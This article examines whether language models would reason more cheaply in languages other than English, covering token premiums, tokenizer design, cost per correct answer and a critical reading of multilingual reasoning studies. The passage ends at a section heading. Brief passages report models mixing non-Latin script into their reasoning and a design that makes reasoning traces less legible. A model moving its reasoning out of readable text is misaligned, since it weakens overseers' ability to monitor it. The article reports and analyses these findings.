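# Would language models reason more efficiently in a language other than English?

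## What does it mean for a model to reason in a language?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, having learned from an enormous amount of writing which piece tends to come next. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, using a few lines for an easy question and many pages for a hard one. Most of this reasoning is in English, which dominates the text they learned from. Longer reasoning takes more computation, so people have asked whether models could do the same work more efficiently in another human language, a programming language, or an invented shorthand, or without words at all.

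The question drew wide attention in January 2025, when users of OpenAI's o1, a model built to work through problems before answering, saw it doing so in Chinese. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* dates one early post to 5 January. A few days later another user, Rishab Jain, reported the same behavior in a conversation of five or more messages, none of them in Chinese. TechSpot collected reports of Persian and other languages too, including on tasks as simple as counting. The final answers were still in English.

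OpenAI did not explain why o1 sometimes switched to Chinese, so others offered explanations. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, suspected the training data. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, more specifically suspected the expert-level reasoning data in science, mathematics and coding that AI companies buy from outside suppliers, many of them in China. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* reports the objection that o1 was just as likely to switch to Hindi or Thai, but gives no counts. Rohan Paul, an AI engineer, thought some languages might be more efficient for some problems. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, compared the model to a bilingual person who does arithmetic in Chinese because each digit is one syllable, and discusses unconscious bias in English because they first learned those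 ideas in English. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta said "It's all just text to it," and doubted that a model distinguishes languages at all.

These hypotheses predict different things. If training data is the cause, models should switch to the languages of that data. If efficiency is the cause, they should switch to whichever language is most efficient for the matter at hand, Chinese or not. If Guzdial is right, a switch need not be explained by any property of a whole language, and a foreign word can appear wherever it is the most likely next word. Researchers have since run tests on models whose reasoning anyone can read.

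Nobody could have settled the matter by observing o1. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI said so at the time, blaming the opacity of commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), users also never saw o1's raw reasoning, only a model-generated summary of it. A Chinese phrase on the screen was therefore only indirect evidence of the language o1 reasoned in. In February 2025, eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reported that OpenAI had begun translating the summaries into the user's language, which would have made later switches harder to spot.

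The switching continued in a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's February 2026 system card (a published safety report) for the model cites Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning was in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for the earlier GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes in an otherwise English sentence, which fits the idea that they help the model reason. It also found them more often when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, which fits the idea that they are a kind of malfunction, and both ideas could be true.

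### Tokens, layers and the written trace

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Before training, developers use a sample of text to fit a tokenizer, the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens. Common strings get their own token, while rare ones are split into several. A language's token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number its English equivalent needs, so a premium of 0.8 means 20% fewer tokens than English. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the English word "undefined" takes one token in the model studied, while each of two Chinese equivalents takes two. Chinese therefore has a premium of 2 for that word. Wang's point about syllables does not change this, because the premium depends only on the number of tokens.

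The model converts each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it based on the preceding tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary only after the last layer. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) described hidden states as "large blocks of illegible numbers" from which researchers had extracted only simple concepts.

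A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation each time it runs through its layers, so a model that must answer at once has only a few runs to work out the answer. If it writes intermediate text first, it gets many more runs, and each can use the text that earlier runs produced. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Its language is the reasoning language, which may differ from the language of the question or the answer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests describing this process in less human terms, as a computation whose length is not fixed in advance. It also mentions theoretical results on how much such text adds to what a model of this design can compute.

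So a trace serves as notes and also gives the model more time to compute. This slightly complicates the case for brevity, because a language that packs an idea into fewer tokens also gives the model fewer runs through its layers to work on that idea. It is not obvious in advance that a model can use fewer tokens without reasoning less well.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* page lists a price of $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that o1's customers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see. At $14 per million, a 20,000-token reasoning trace costs 28 cents, not counting the answer.

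### How training shapes the trace

People first got traces by asking for them, with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is trained to write a trace without being asked. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while its reasoning model o1 solved 74%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought before responding.

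Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, an automatic checker scores each attempt by its final answer, regardless of what the trace contains. This method became a standard stage of training in 2025, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025).

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the fullest public account of how a model is trained to reason, describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For the simpler one, R1-Zero, the developers started with a model that had only learned to continue text and had it write 16 attempts at each question. A mathematics attempt earned a reward if its final answer was correct and in a fixed format, and a program earned one if it passed a set of tests. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning between the proper markers.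 The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. A Chinese word in a correct attempt therefore becomes more probable whether or not it helped. Over many thousands of attempts, these accidental effects should mostly cancel, leaving the changes that are associated with success. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

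That reward didn't depend on which language the model used, and R1-Zero's traces sometimes combined English and Chinese, which is known as language mixing. DeepSeek attributed this to the underlying model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese, which is roughly Delangue's explanation. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the chosen language. This made the traces easier to read, but DeepSeek reports that it slightly lowered performance.

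R1-Zero's reward did not favour brevity either, apart from a length limit of 32,768 tokens, which the developers later doubled. The traces grew longer as training went on. This counts against the simplest form of the economy hypothesis, at least for models trained this way, because such training favours a language in which more attempts succeed, and saving tokens alone gives a language no advantage until the traces reach the limit. OpenAI's announcement of o1 does not describe its reward in this detail, so o1's training may have included a penalty on length.

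### Trace, layers and computation without words

When people say that a model "thinks in English", they may mean that its trace is in English, which anyone who has the trace can check by counting. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested a model called s1 on questions in four languages and found that at least 92.5% of the sentences in its traces were purely English. In most of the other sentences, s1 quoted a phrase from the question in the original language and then reasoned about it. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* found more mixing in QwQ-32B-preview, an open model. On a set of mathematics problems, the model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts, with about seven switches per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts.

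A different claim is that a model's hidden layers work in something like English, whatever language the trace is in. A hidden state is a list of numbers and belongs to no language, but it can be more like the states that lead the model to produce an English word than those that lead it to produce a French one. Researchers can check this with the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's to find the word it is closest to. In principle, a model could write flawless French while its middle layers look English throughout. The layers might also favour no language, as one commentator quoted by Gizmodo supposed of o1, and words from a particular language might appear only in the last few layers.

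A model's written reasoning trace is poor evidence of which language its internal layers use. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests that English, and to a lesser extent Chinese, "serve as internal pivot languages", because models mix languages most often when the question is in neither. That may be right, but a model would behave the same way if it had merely seen more worked solutions in English and Chinese than in other languages, and fell back on those two when writing.

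Models also do latent reasoning, which is computation that never becomes words. Every model does some of it, since each token comes from a pass through the layers that isn't written down, but the amount of reasoning that is latent varies. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the answer depended on each written step (necessity) and whether that step alone was enough to recover the answer (sufficiency). For OpenAI's o4-mini, necessity was 74–88% on five of six tasks and sufficiency no more than 2%, so the model was evidently using what it wrote. On the remaining task, a set of medical questions, necessity fell to 24%. For most of the general-purpose models in the study, the written steps had little effect on the answer.

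Changing the language of a reasoning trace may change what the model can work out if its answer depends on the trace. If the answer doesn't depend on it, a denser language only saves tokens, and leaving the trace out would save more. Some designs may also deliberately move reasoning out of the text. The trade site Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which makes its trace less legible than its predecessor's.

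### Cost per correct answer

A sensible measure of efficiency has to count both tokens and correct answers, since a short trace is no use if its answer is wrong. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) divides the expected cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time, for example, needs four attempts on average, and one that never succeeds has an infinite cost. Because a given model's price per token is the same in every language, we can compare languages by tokens per correct answer, which is the average number of tokens per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

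To compare a language with English, three ratios are enough. Let r be the token premium. Let v be the amount of content the model writes in that language relative to English, because a model may ramble in one language and be terse in another. Let a be its accuracy relative to English. An attempt then uses r × v times as many tokens as an English attempt and succeeds a times as often, which gives

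relative cost per correct answer = r × v / a

Anything below 1 beats English.

Suppose a model reasoning in English uses 1,000 tokens per attempt and gets 80% of its attempts right, so it uses 1,250 tokens per correct answer. In a second language it writes the same content in 800 tokens but gets only 60% right, so it uses about 1,333 tokens per correct answer. In the formula, r is 0.8, v is 1 and a is 0.75, which gives about 1.07, meaning the second language uses about 7% more tokens per correct answer. It would have broken even at 64% accuracy. If accuracy had stayed at 80% but the model had written 30% more content, the second language would still have used 4% more tokens, since 0.8 × 1.3 is 1.04.

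The break-even point depends on a ratio, so a smaller drop in accuracy cancels the 20% saving when problems are hard. If accuracy in English is 95%, it takes a drop of 19 percentage points to cancel the saving, compared with four points if accuracy is 20%.

The formula assumes that retries are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real failures tend to cluster on particular problems. If a model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the other half, its accuracy is 50% and the formula predicts a correct answer every two attempts, which is false for every problem in the set. Researchers can detect this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If attempts were independent with a 50% chance of success, pass@10 would be 99.9%, but in the clustered case it stays at 50%. Reasoning in a language the model handles poorly could well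 cause repeated failures on the same problems, because a model that misinterprets a word once will probably do so again. Erol and colleagues partly address this by calculating the cost of each problem separately and letting a human expert, at an expert's wage, take over where the model is too expensive.

The formula also assumes there is a way to check each answer, so that someone knows when to stop retrying. Tests do this for code, and an answer key does it for exam problems. A person with a medical question usually has neither. They get one answer, and a wrong one may do harm that a token count doesn't include. Accuracy therefore deserves more weight than the formula gives it when answers can't be checked.

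Even so, the measure can show when extra expense is worthwhile, which token counts alone cannot. In the comparison by Erol and colleagues, which includes the expert's fee when the expert steps in, a correct two-digit addition cost about 1.9 cents with o1 and 0.23 cents with GPT-4o, but a correct AIME answer cost $2.85 with o1 and $14.01 with GPT-4o. The comparison varied the model rather than the language, but the same arithmetic applies. A language that makes reasoning more expensive wastes money on easy problems but can lower the cost per correct answer on hard ones if it yields enough additional correct answers.

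A denser language saves tokens, but a model is less likely to make mistakes in a language with more training data, because it has learned that language better. English has more training data than any other language. It may also get much of the token savings of a denser language, because developers fit the tokenizer to a sample of text, and a language that makes up much of the sample gets more whole-word tokens. So a language that uses few syllables or little space on the page can still take a model many tokens to write.

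## Do other languages say the same thing in fewer tokens?

Languages differ in how much information they pack into a syllable. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that people speak the denser languages more slowly, so different languages convey information at similar rates per second. For example, a language that carries 8 bits per syllable and is spoken at 5 syllables per second would convey 40 bits per second, as would one that carries 5 bits per syllable and is spoken at 8 syllables per second.

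A model can't compensate by generating tokens faster, so a text with twice as many tokens takes roughly twice as long to write and costs twice as much. Density in speech is also a poor guide to the token premium, because "information" has four syllables but is usually a single token, while a rare one-syllable word may take two or three.

### How a tokenizer comes to favor common languages

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 1994 data-compression scheme. The method starts with a vocabulary of single letters or, in most current models, single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It counts how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and adds that token to the vocabulary. It repeats this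 until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance. To split a new text into tokens, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

A sample might contain the English word "the" 90 times and its Swedish counterpart "den" 10 times. At first each word takes three tokens, one per letter. The pairs t-h and h-e each occur 90 times, while d-e and e-n each occur 10 times, so the first merge might create "th" and the second would join it to "e". Now "the" is one token and "den" is still three, so Swedish has a premium of 3. Two more merges would make "den" a single token as well, but only if the vocabulary has room for them. If the counts had been reversed, English would have had the premium.

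Real vocabularies have room for far more merges, but the same thing happens as the last places are filled. Each new entry goes to the most frequent pair in the whole sample, and a pair that is common only in a language rare in that sample may be no more frequent overall than a fairly obscure English one.

### Measured premiums

In October 2026, the CLEAR institute published an example sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic, so the premiums are 2 and 6. Larger measurements give similar results. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) compared 31 languages using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024. Amharic's premium reached 10 on older tokenizers and was still 6.8 on the newest commercial one. Indigenous South American languages had premiums between 1.6 and 2.7 on tokenizers meant for worldwide use.

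The languages of wealthy countries also take more tokens than English. For *The Nordic token tax* (2026), Niklas Silfverström of the company Klang sent the same 3,000 sentences to twelve of the newest models and counted the tokens each one billed. Swedish took between 32% and 68% more tokens than English, depending on the model, and Finnish took up to twice as many. Each of the four Nordic languages tested took at least 30% more tokens than English on every model.

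Silfverström illustrates this with "meeting", which is one token in GPT-6.1's vocabulary, and the Swedish "mötet", which is two. The comparison is a little unfair, because "mötet" means "the meeting", which is also two tokens. Single words are easy to mismatch like this, so the figures for whole translated texts are more reliable.

Some published ratios are much higher because they are calculated from tokens per word. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), which compares 24 tokenizers across 15 languages, reports that the tokenizer of the early model GPT-2 uses 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. But it treats anything between two spaces as a word, and Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so one "word" can be a whole sentence. The ratio per character is 8.8.

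### Why shorter Chinese text can still take more tokens

Chinese may not save tokens, though it looks like the best candidate because one character often means the same as a whole English word. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes and an English letter as one, so a tokenizer with no merges for a character uses three tokens for it. Even a tokenizer that has a single token for the character may not combine it with neighboring characters, whereas most common English words are a single token.

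Chinese does have one advantage, which is that it's written without spaces between words. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before merging pieces of it into tokens, and no merge can cross a split, so English can't do much better than one token per word. In Chinese, a tokenizer can merge several words into one token if they occur side by side often enough.

Chiu compared Chinese with English on tokenizers from Chinese and American developers, using about 50,000 characters of Wikipedia articles in each language. The articles weren't translations of one another, so the result is a ratio of tokens per character, not a premium. We can still use it to work out how short a Chinese translation would have to be to match the English token count. For example, if a Chinese character takes 2.5 times as many tokens as an English one, the translation must have at most 40% as many characters.

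| Tokenizer | Developer | Tokens per character, Chinese relative to English | Length at which Chinese breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 2.1 | 48% of the English characters |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba (China) | 2.4 | 42% |
| Gemma 2 | Google (US) | 2.5 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) | 2.8 | 36% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | 4.1 | 24% |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI (US) | 6.6 | 15% |

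(Chiu's discussion gives 1.1 for Qwen2.5, but the paper's tables have 2.4.)

At these rates, a translation one third as long as the English would save tokens on the first four tokenizers and use more on the other two. A translation 45% as long would save tokens only on DeepSeek's. Because the articles cover different subjects, the comparison can't show which length is more realistic, and any saving could well be small. The developer's country also matters less than one might expect. Google's rate is much closer to DeepSeek's than to Microsoft's, probably because Google's vocabulary is more than twice the size of Microsoft's and so has more room for Chinese.

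### Can a better tokenizer remove the premium?

Someone who favors reasoning in another language could reply that these numbers reflect how developers built their tokenizers, and that they could build them differently. *The Hidden Cost of Tokenization* (2026) makes this argument, calling tokenization "an active design decision". The change from GPT-4's tokenizer, which had about 100,000 entries, to GPT-4o's, which had about 200,000, is strong evidence for it. On the same 997 translated sentences, the premium fell from 7.6 to 2.0 for Tamil, from 4.8 to 1.6 for Hindi and from 8.9 to just under 2 for Malayalam. The English versions also got about 1% shorter, so these languages didn't gain at the expense of English. The larger vocabulary may not explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI may also have changed the sample of text it used to build the tokenizer.

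Changing the sample can help a language even when the sample contains none of it. Camara found that for 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages of the Global South, a vocabulary built from Portuguese gave lower premiums than every global tokenizer tested. For Guarani and Quechua, the reduction was about 24%.

Foroutan and colleagues changed the merging rule instead. At each step, their program finds the language that the current vocabulary compresses worst and adds the most frequent pair from that language. In the example with "the" and "den", the first merge might still create "th", but the second would come from Swedish. Each word would then take two tokens, whereas the ordinary method leaves "the" with one and "den" with three. On real text, this reduced inequality between languages, as measured by the Gini coefficient, by up to 89%. The total number of tokens across all languages barely changed.

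So developers can remove much of the premium. But a language's premium has to fall below 1 for it to use fewer tokens than English, and a method that equalizes languages gives no reason to expect that. A fairer test is to give each language its own tokenizer. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this for 97 languages in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers, using 300 megabytes of text per language, and compared them at equal vocabulary sizes. If English did well only because tokenizers are usually trained on more of it, its advantage should have disappeared.

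English still had one of the lowest token counts, while Mandarin and Japanese were among the seven languages with the highest counts at one or more vocabulary sizes. A small vocabulary probably raises Mandarin's count because thousands of separate characters need entries before there is room for combinations of them. The test may have favored English somewhat, since the test sentences in the other languages were translations from English.

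Arnett and colleagues then looked for ways to narrow the gaps. Building the tokenizers from translated text, so that the samples matched in content, reduced token counts by only about 1% on average in the seven worst languages. A larger vocabulary reduced counts overall but left the languages about as far apart. Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language narrowed the gaps, as did letting merges cross spaces, which allows a common phrase to become one token. Merging across spaces also lowered the average count, though Arnett and colleagues suggest that putting so much text into a token might leave a model too little computation for each one. Developers could also give common reasoning phrases their own tokens, in English as easily as in any other language.

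The languages a multilingual model handles also share one vocabulary, so an entry for Mandarin takes space that could have gone to Tamil. Developers can enlarge the vocabulary, but the model computes a probability for every entry each time it writes a token, so a larger vocabulary means more computation per token.

At least one language, Indonesian, takes fewer tokens than English on a tokenizer that suits it. BLOOM, an open model whose developers aimed to cover 46 languages, has a vocabulary of about 251,000 entries. With its tokenizer, the 997 sentences take 25,264 tokens in Indonesian and 25,972 in English, a premium of 0.97 for Indonesian. With the tokenizer of the Chinese model Qwen3, Indonesian's premium is 1.54. Even BLOOM's tokenizer saves only 3%, and a drop in accuracy from 80% in English to 77.6% in Indonesian would cancel that saving. These counts come from translated sentences,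 and a model's own reasoning may be longer or shorter in one language than in another.

### Do models make more mistakes in languages with high premiums?

Models also tend to do badly in languages with high premiums. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and five subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law. For each of ten models and each subject, they fitted a line relating accuracy to tokens per word. All 50 lines sloped downwards. Twelve slopes remained statistically significant after a correction for running so many tests, and in those, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word.

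Fifty out of fifty is less conclusive than it sounds, because every line uses the same 16 languages. If one of them has little text for developers to train on, all ten models will probably do badly in it, and most of their tokenizers will probably cut it into small pieces. The shortage of text could cause both the premium and the errors, without either causing the other. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two explanations.

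Chiu tried to separate the effect of tokenization from that of the amount of training text, using seven models and 11 languages. A model scored better in languages where its tokenizer kept more words whole. This remained true after Chiu adjusted for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, a rough stand-in for the amount of training text. Chiu also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, which share a tokenizer and a training mixture. Each tenfold increase in size added 34.9 points in English but only 25.8 in Hindi, where the tokenizer keeps very few words whole. But Qwen's developers presumably trained it on much more English than Hindi, which could produce the same pattern. Wikipedia is also an imperfect guide to the training data, as Chiu notes.

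A more informative test is to change the tokenizer and see whether accuracy changes. Foroutan and colleagues trained some models with their rebalanced tokenizer and others with an ordinary one, and the two groups performed about equally well on 12 multilingual benchmarks. If splitting words into small pieces were a major cause of errors, removing most of the inequality should have raised scores in the languages that had been worst off. An overall score could hide gains in a few languages, but the result suggests that training data explains more of the correlation than the tokenizer does.

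How much a better tokenizer could help depends on why models make more errors in a language. Suppose a model writes the same content in English and in a language with a premium of 2, but is only 80% as accurate in that language. It then uses 2.5 times as many tokens per correct answer as in English. If the tokenizer causes the extra errors, a new one could fix both problems and bring the token count down to the English level. If a shortage of training text causes them, the model would still need 25% more tokens per correct answer after the premium was removed.

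## Do models use fewer tokens when they reason in another language?

A model can use fewer tokens in a language with a premium above 1 if it writes less in that language. To test this, researchers have to count the tokens models use when they do their own reasoning in each language.

In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) tested three open models in English and seven other languages. They concluded that reasoning in another language uses 20–40% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy. Their results support a saving for some models and languages, but it is less consistent than they concluded, and accuracy fell on hard problems.

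### An experiment in eight languages

The three models were DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and QwQ-32B. The study's tables list QwQ-32B as Qwen 2.5, the model it is built on. The study gave each model mathematics problems in English and told it to reason in a particular language but give the final answer in English. This is a more direct test than most because only the reasoning language changed.

The problems came from two easier sets, MATH500 and the 2023 AMC (an American high-school contest), and two harder ones, the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Each model attempted every problem 16 times in each language, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt.

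Models don't always reason in the language they are told to use, so Ahuja and colleagues used two new measures. Target language consistency is the share of traces that a language-identification program identifies as being in the requested language. Target-language pass@4 is the same as ordinary pass@4, except that an attempt succeeds only if the answer is correct and the trace is in the requested language.

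They used all 16 attempts to estimate pass@4, the chance that at least one of four randomly chosen attempts succeeds. For example, if four of the 16 succeeded, 495 of the 1,820 ways to choose four attempts would include only failures, so pass@4 would be 1 − 495/1,820, or 73%.

Pass@4 can hide a large loss of accuracy. If a model succeeds on all 16 attempts in English but only eight in Korean, its accuracy halves, while its pass@4 falls only from 100% to 96%. The study's appendix also gives the average accuracy of single attempts that complied with the language instruction, which is more useful for calculating costs.

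### How large were the savings?

At least 97% of DeepSeek R1's traces were in the requested language, except in Arabic, where 90% were. Its English traces averaged 3,816 tokens across the four sets. Compared with English, it used 44% fewer tokens in Korean, 30% fewer in Spanish, 28% fewer in Arabic, 21% fewer in Chinese, 14% fewer in Russian, and 8% fewer in both Turkish and Hindi. The savings in Spanish, Arabic and Chinese are within the claimed range, those in Korean are above it, and those in the other three languages are below it.

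The tables describe their figures as percentage changes from English but print a decrease as a positive number. In the appendix, R1's average falls from 3,816 tokens in English to 3,009 in Chinese, and the main table lists this decrease as 21.1%. A negative number is therefore an increase. R1 used 14% more tokens in Hindi than in English on the 2024 AIME, and in Turkish it used 12% more on the AMC and 11% more on the 2024 AIME. These increases contradict Ahuja and colleagues' claim that other languages saved tokens in every setting.

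The appendix also contradicts one of the most attractive results. In the main table, Qwen 3 lost only 1.7% of its English pass@4 when it reasoned in Spanish, and it used 73% fewer tokens. In the appendix, its pass@4 falls from 0.92 in English to 0.75 in Spanish, a loss of about 18%.

Some of the largest savings came from models that rarely used the requested language. QwQ-32B apparently used 88% fewer tokens when asked to reason in Spanish and 90% fewer in Korean, but only 6% of its traces were in those languages. If the rest were ordinary traces in English or Chinese, the average token count should have been much closer to the English average. The model may often have written almost nothing, or the average may leave out traces in the wrong language. Either way, these figures don't measure how efficiently QwQ-32B reasons in Spanish or Korean.

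When asked to reason in Chinese or Russian, Qwen 3 did so in nearly all its traces. It used 28% fewer tokens in Chinese and 36% fewer in Russian than in English, while its pass@4 fell from 0.92 to 0.89 and 0.90, respectively. The 73% reduction for Spanish is much weaker evidence, because only 58% of those traces were in Spanish.

### Do the savings survive the wrong answers?

On the 2025 AIME, R1's pass@4 fell from 0.81 in English to 0.61 in Korean, a loss of about a quarter. The average loss across the seven languages was 12.5%. R1's accuracy per attempt fell by a larger share, from 66% in English to 46% in Korean, a loss of 30%. In Spanish, pass@4 fell by only 2.5%, but accuracy per attempt fell to 55%, a loss of 17%.

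Even so, the Korean traces were short enough to make up for the extra failures. R1 used about 7,980 tokens per attempt in English and 4,170 in Korean. Dividing by accuracy gives about 12,090 tokens per correct answer in English and 9,060 in Korean, which is about 25% fewer.

The same calculation for each language and problem set gives the following costs per correct answer relative to English.

| R1's reasoning language | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
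|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Russian | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Turkish | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.34 | 0.98 |

English requires more tokens in 23 of the 28 comparisons. This is better evidence for the efficiency hypothesis than the headline claim because it takes wrong answers into account, but it covers only one model. A similar table can't be made for Qwen 3 because the appendix lists identical accuracy figures for Qwen 3 and QwQ-32B, and at least one set must be a mistake.

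The AIME columns are also uncertain because each exam year has only 30 problems, and the ratio for a given language can change a lot between years. The Hindi-to-English token ratio was 1.34 in 2024 and 0.98 in 2025. On MATH500, R1 scored 75% in English, lower than on the much harder 2024 AIME, so the automatic checker may have rejected many correct answers. If it did so equally in every language, the ratios would still be about right.

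A more serious drawback is that R1's failures cluster on particular problems. If attempts at the 2025 AIME had been independent, four attempts would have included a correct answer 99% of the time in English and 91% of the time in Korean. The actual rates were 81% and 61%. A user who has R1 reason in Korean pays less per correct answer but has about twice as many problems unsolved after four attempts. More retries in Korean may not help with those, so a user who needs them solved could have to pay for attempts in English as well.

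### Is a shorter trace concise, or did the model give up early?

If the other languages need more tokens than English for the same content, R1's savings can't come from its tokenizer, so the model must have written less content. Ahuja and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o translate the other traces into English and comparing the translations' lengths with those of the original English traces. Since both texts are in English, the token premium no longer affects the comparison, and any remaining difference should be in content. They report that the translations were still much shorter but don't tabulate the lengths.

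The weak point of this test is that the translator may shorten the text. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and chose not to use translated traces, because translating a chain of thought "returns a tidy summary". If GPT-4o left out hesitations and repeated checks, its translations would be shorter than the originals even if the model had written as much in Korean as in English. Translating the English traces into Korean and back would have shown how much text the translator removes, but the study reports no such comparison.

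In *Isolating the Language Shell*, Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) separate the premium from the amount of content in another way. They translated English solutions to about 7,000 grade-school mathematics problems, keeping the equations and the order of the steps. A second model checked a selection of the translations and found no added or missing information in at least 98.8% of them. On Qwen's tokenizer, the solutions took 1.31 times as many tokens in Korean as in English, 1.23 times in German and 1.06 times in Chinese. On Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, the ratios were 1.15, 1.11 and 1.04.

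Qwen 3 used 0.72 times as many tokens in Chinese as in English. If the Chinese premium is also 1.06 on harder problems, the model wrote roughly 0.68 times as much content in Chinese (0.72/1.06). This reduction of about a third more than offset the small premium.

An example from *EfficientXLang* shows that a model may check its work less when it reasons in another language. Qwen 3 had to simplify the square root of 242. In English, it factored 242 into 2 × 11 × 11 and got 11√2, then squared the result to check it, factored 242 again by dividing by 11 first, and confirmed the answer again. In Chinese, it factored the number once, gave the same answer and stopped. The extra checks were unnecessary on such an easy problem, but they might have caught a mistake on a hard one.

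Ahuja and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the English trace or the translation was better. It preferred the translation in more than 90% of cases for several languages. But they included only problems that the model had solved in both languages, which excluded any trace that was short because the model had given up and answered wrongly. They also told the judge to favor concise reasoning, so a preference for shorter traces is partly built in. For R1's Chinese traces on MATH500, GPT-4o preferred the translation in only 56% of cases, which is not statistically significant. Some comparisons for the 2024 AIME used as few as five problems.

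R1's accuracy gives some support to the idea that it stopped too early. On the 2025 AIME, its shortest traces were in Korean, where it lost the most accuracy, and its longest traces outside English were in Russian, where it lost the least. But short traces can't explain all the losses, because on the 2024 AIME, R1 wrote more tokens in Turkish and Hindi than in English and still lost 17% and 15% of its accuracy.

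The value of extra checking may also depend on the language. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) reports that on grade-school mathematics problems, English traces that include self-questioning tend to be more accurate, while in most other languages, traces that include questioning of the problem statement tend to be less accurate. If extra checking helps less in Korean than in English, omitting it in Korean would reduce accuracy only slightly. But the questioning may result from misreading the problem, in which case the misreading would explain the lower accuracy.

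Other reports of very short traces count characters, which makes the savings look larger. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared eight reasoning models' outputs on moral questions and found that the Chinese outputs had about a quarter as many characters as the English ones. At the rates Chiu measured on Wikipedia articles, the Chinese text would take about half as many tokens as the English with DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer, and slightly more tokens than the English with Phi-4's. The Chinese outputs may also be shorter partly because the models skipped steps or learned a terser style in Chinese.

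Training can also shorten a trace for reasons unrelated to its language. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained a model to reason in Japanese and compared it with the Qwen 3 model it was derived from, which reasons in English. On a biology question that both answered correctly, the Japanese trace had 1,646 characters and the English one 11,963. Jinnai suspects the Japanese trace was shorter because the training penalized outputs longer than 4,096 tokens. The training also seems to have added some useless text. About 85% of the Japanese traces begin with the question of whether the model is permitted to solve the problem, probably because the model could get a reward only if its trace had at least ten tokens.

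If a model saves tokens mainly by writing less, it may not need to switch languages. Developers can also reward a model for writing shorter traces in English. Ahuja and colleagues mention such methods and note that they require retraining, unlike a change of prompt. They didn't compare the two approaches, so a terse English trace might use fewer tokens than a terse Korean one.

### Do Chinese prompts save tokens on coding tasks?

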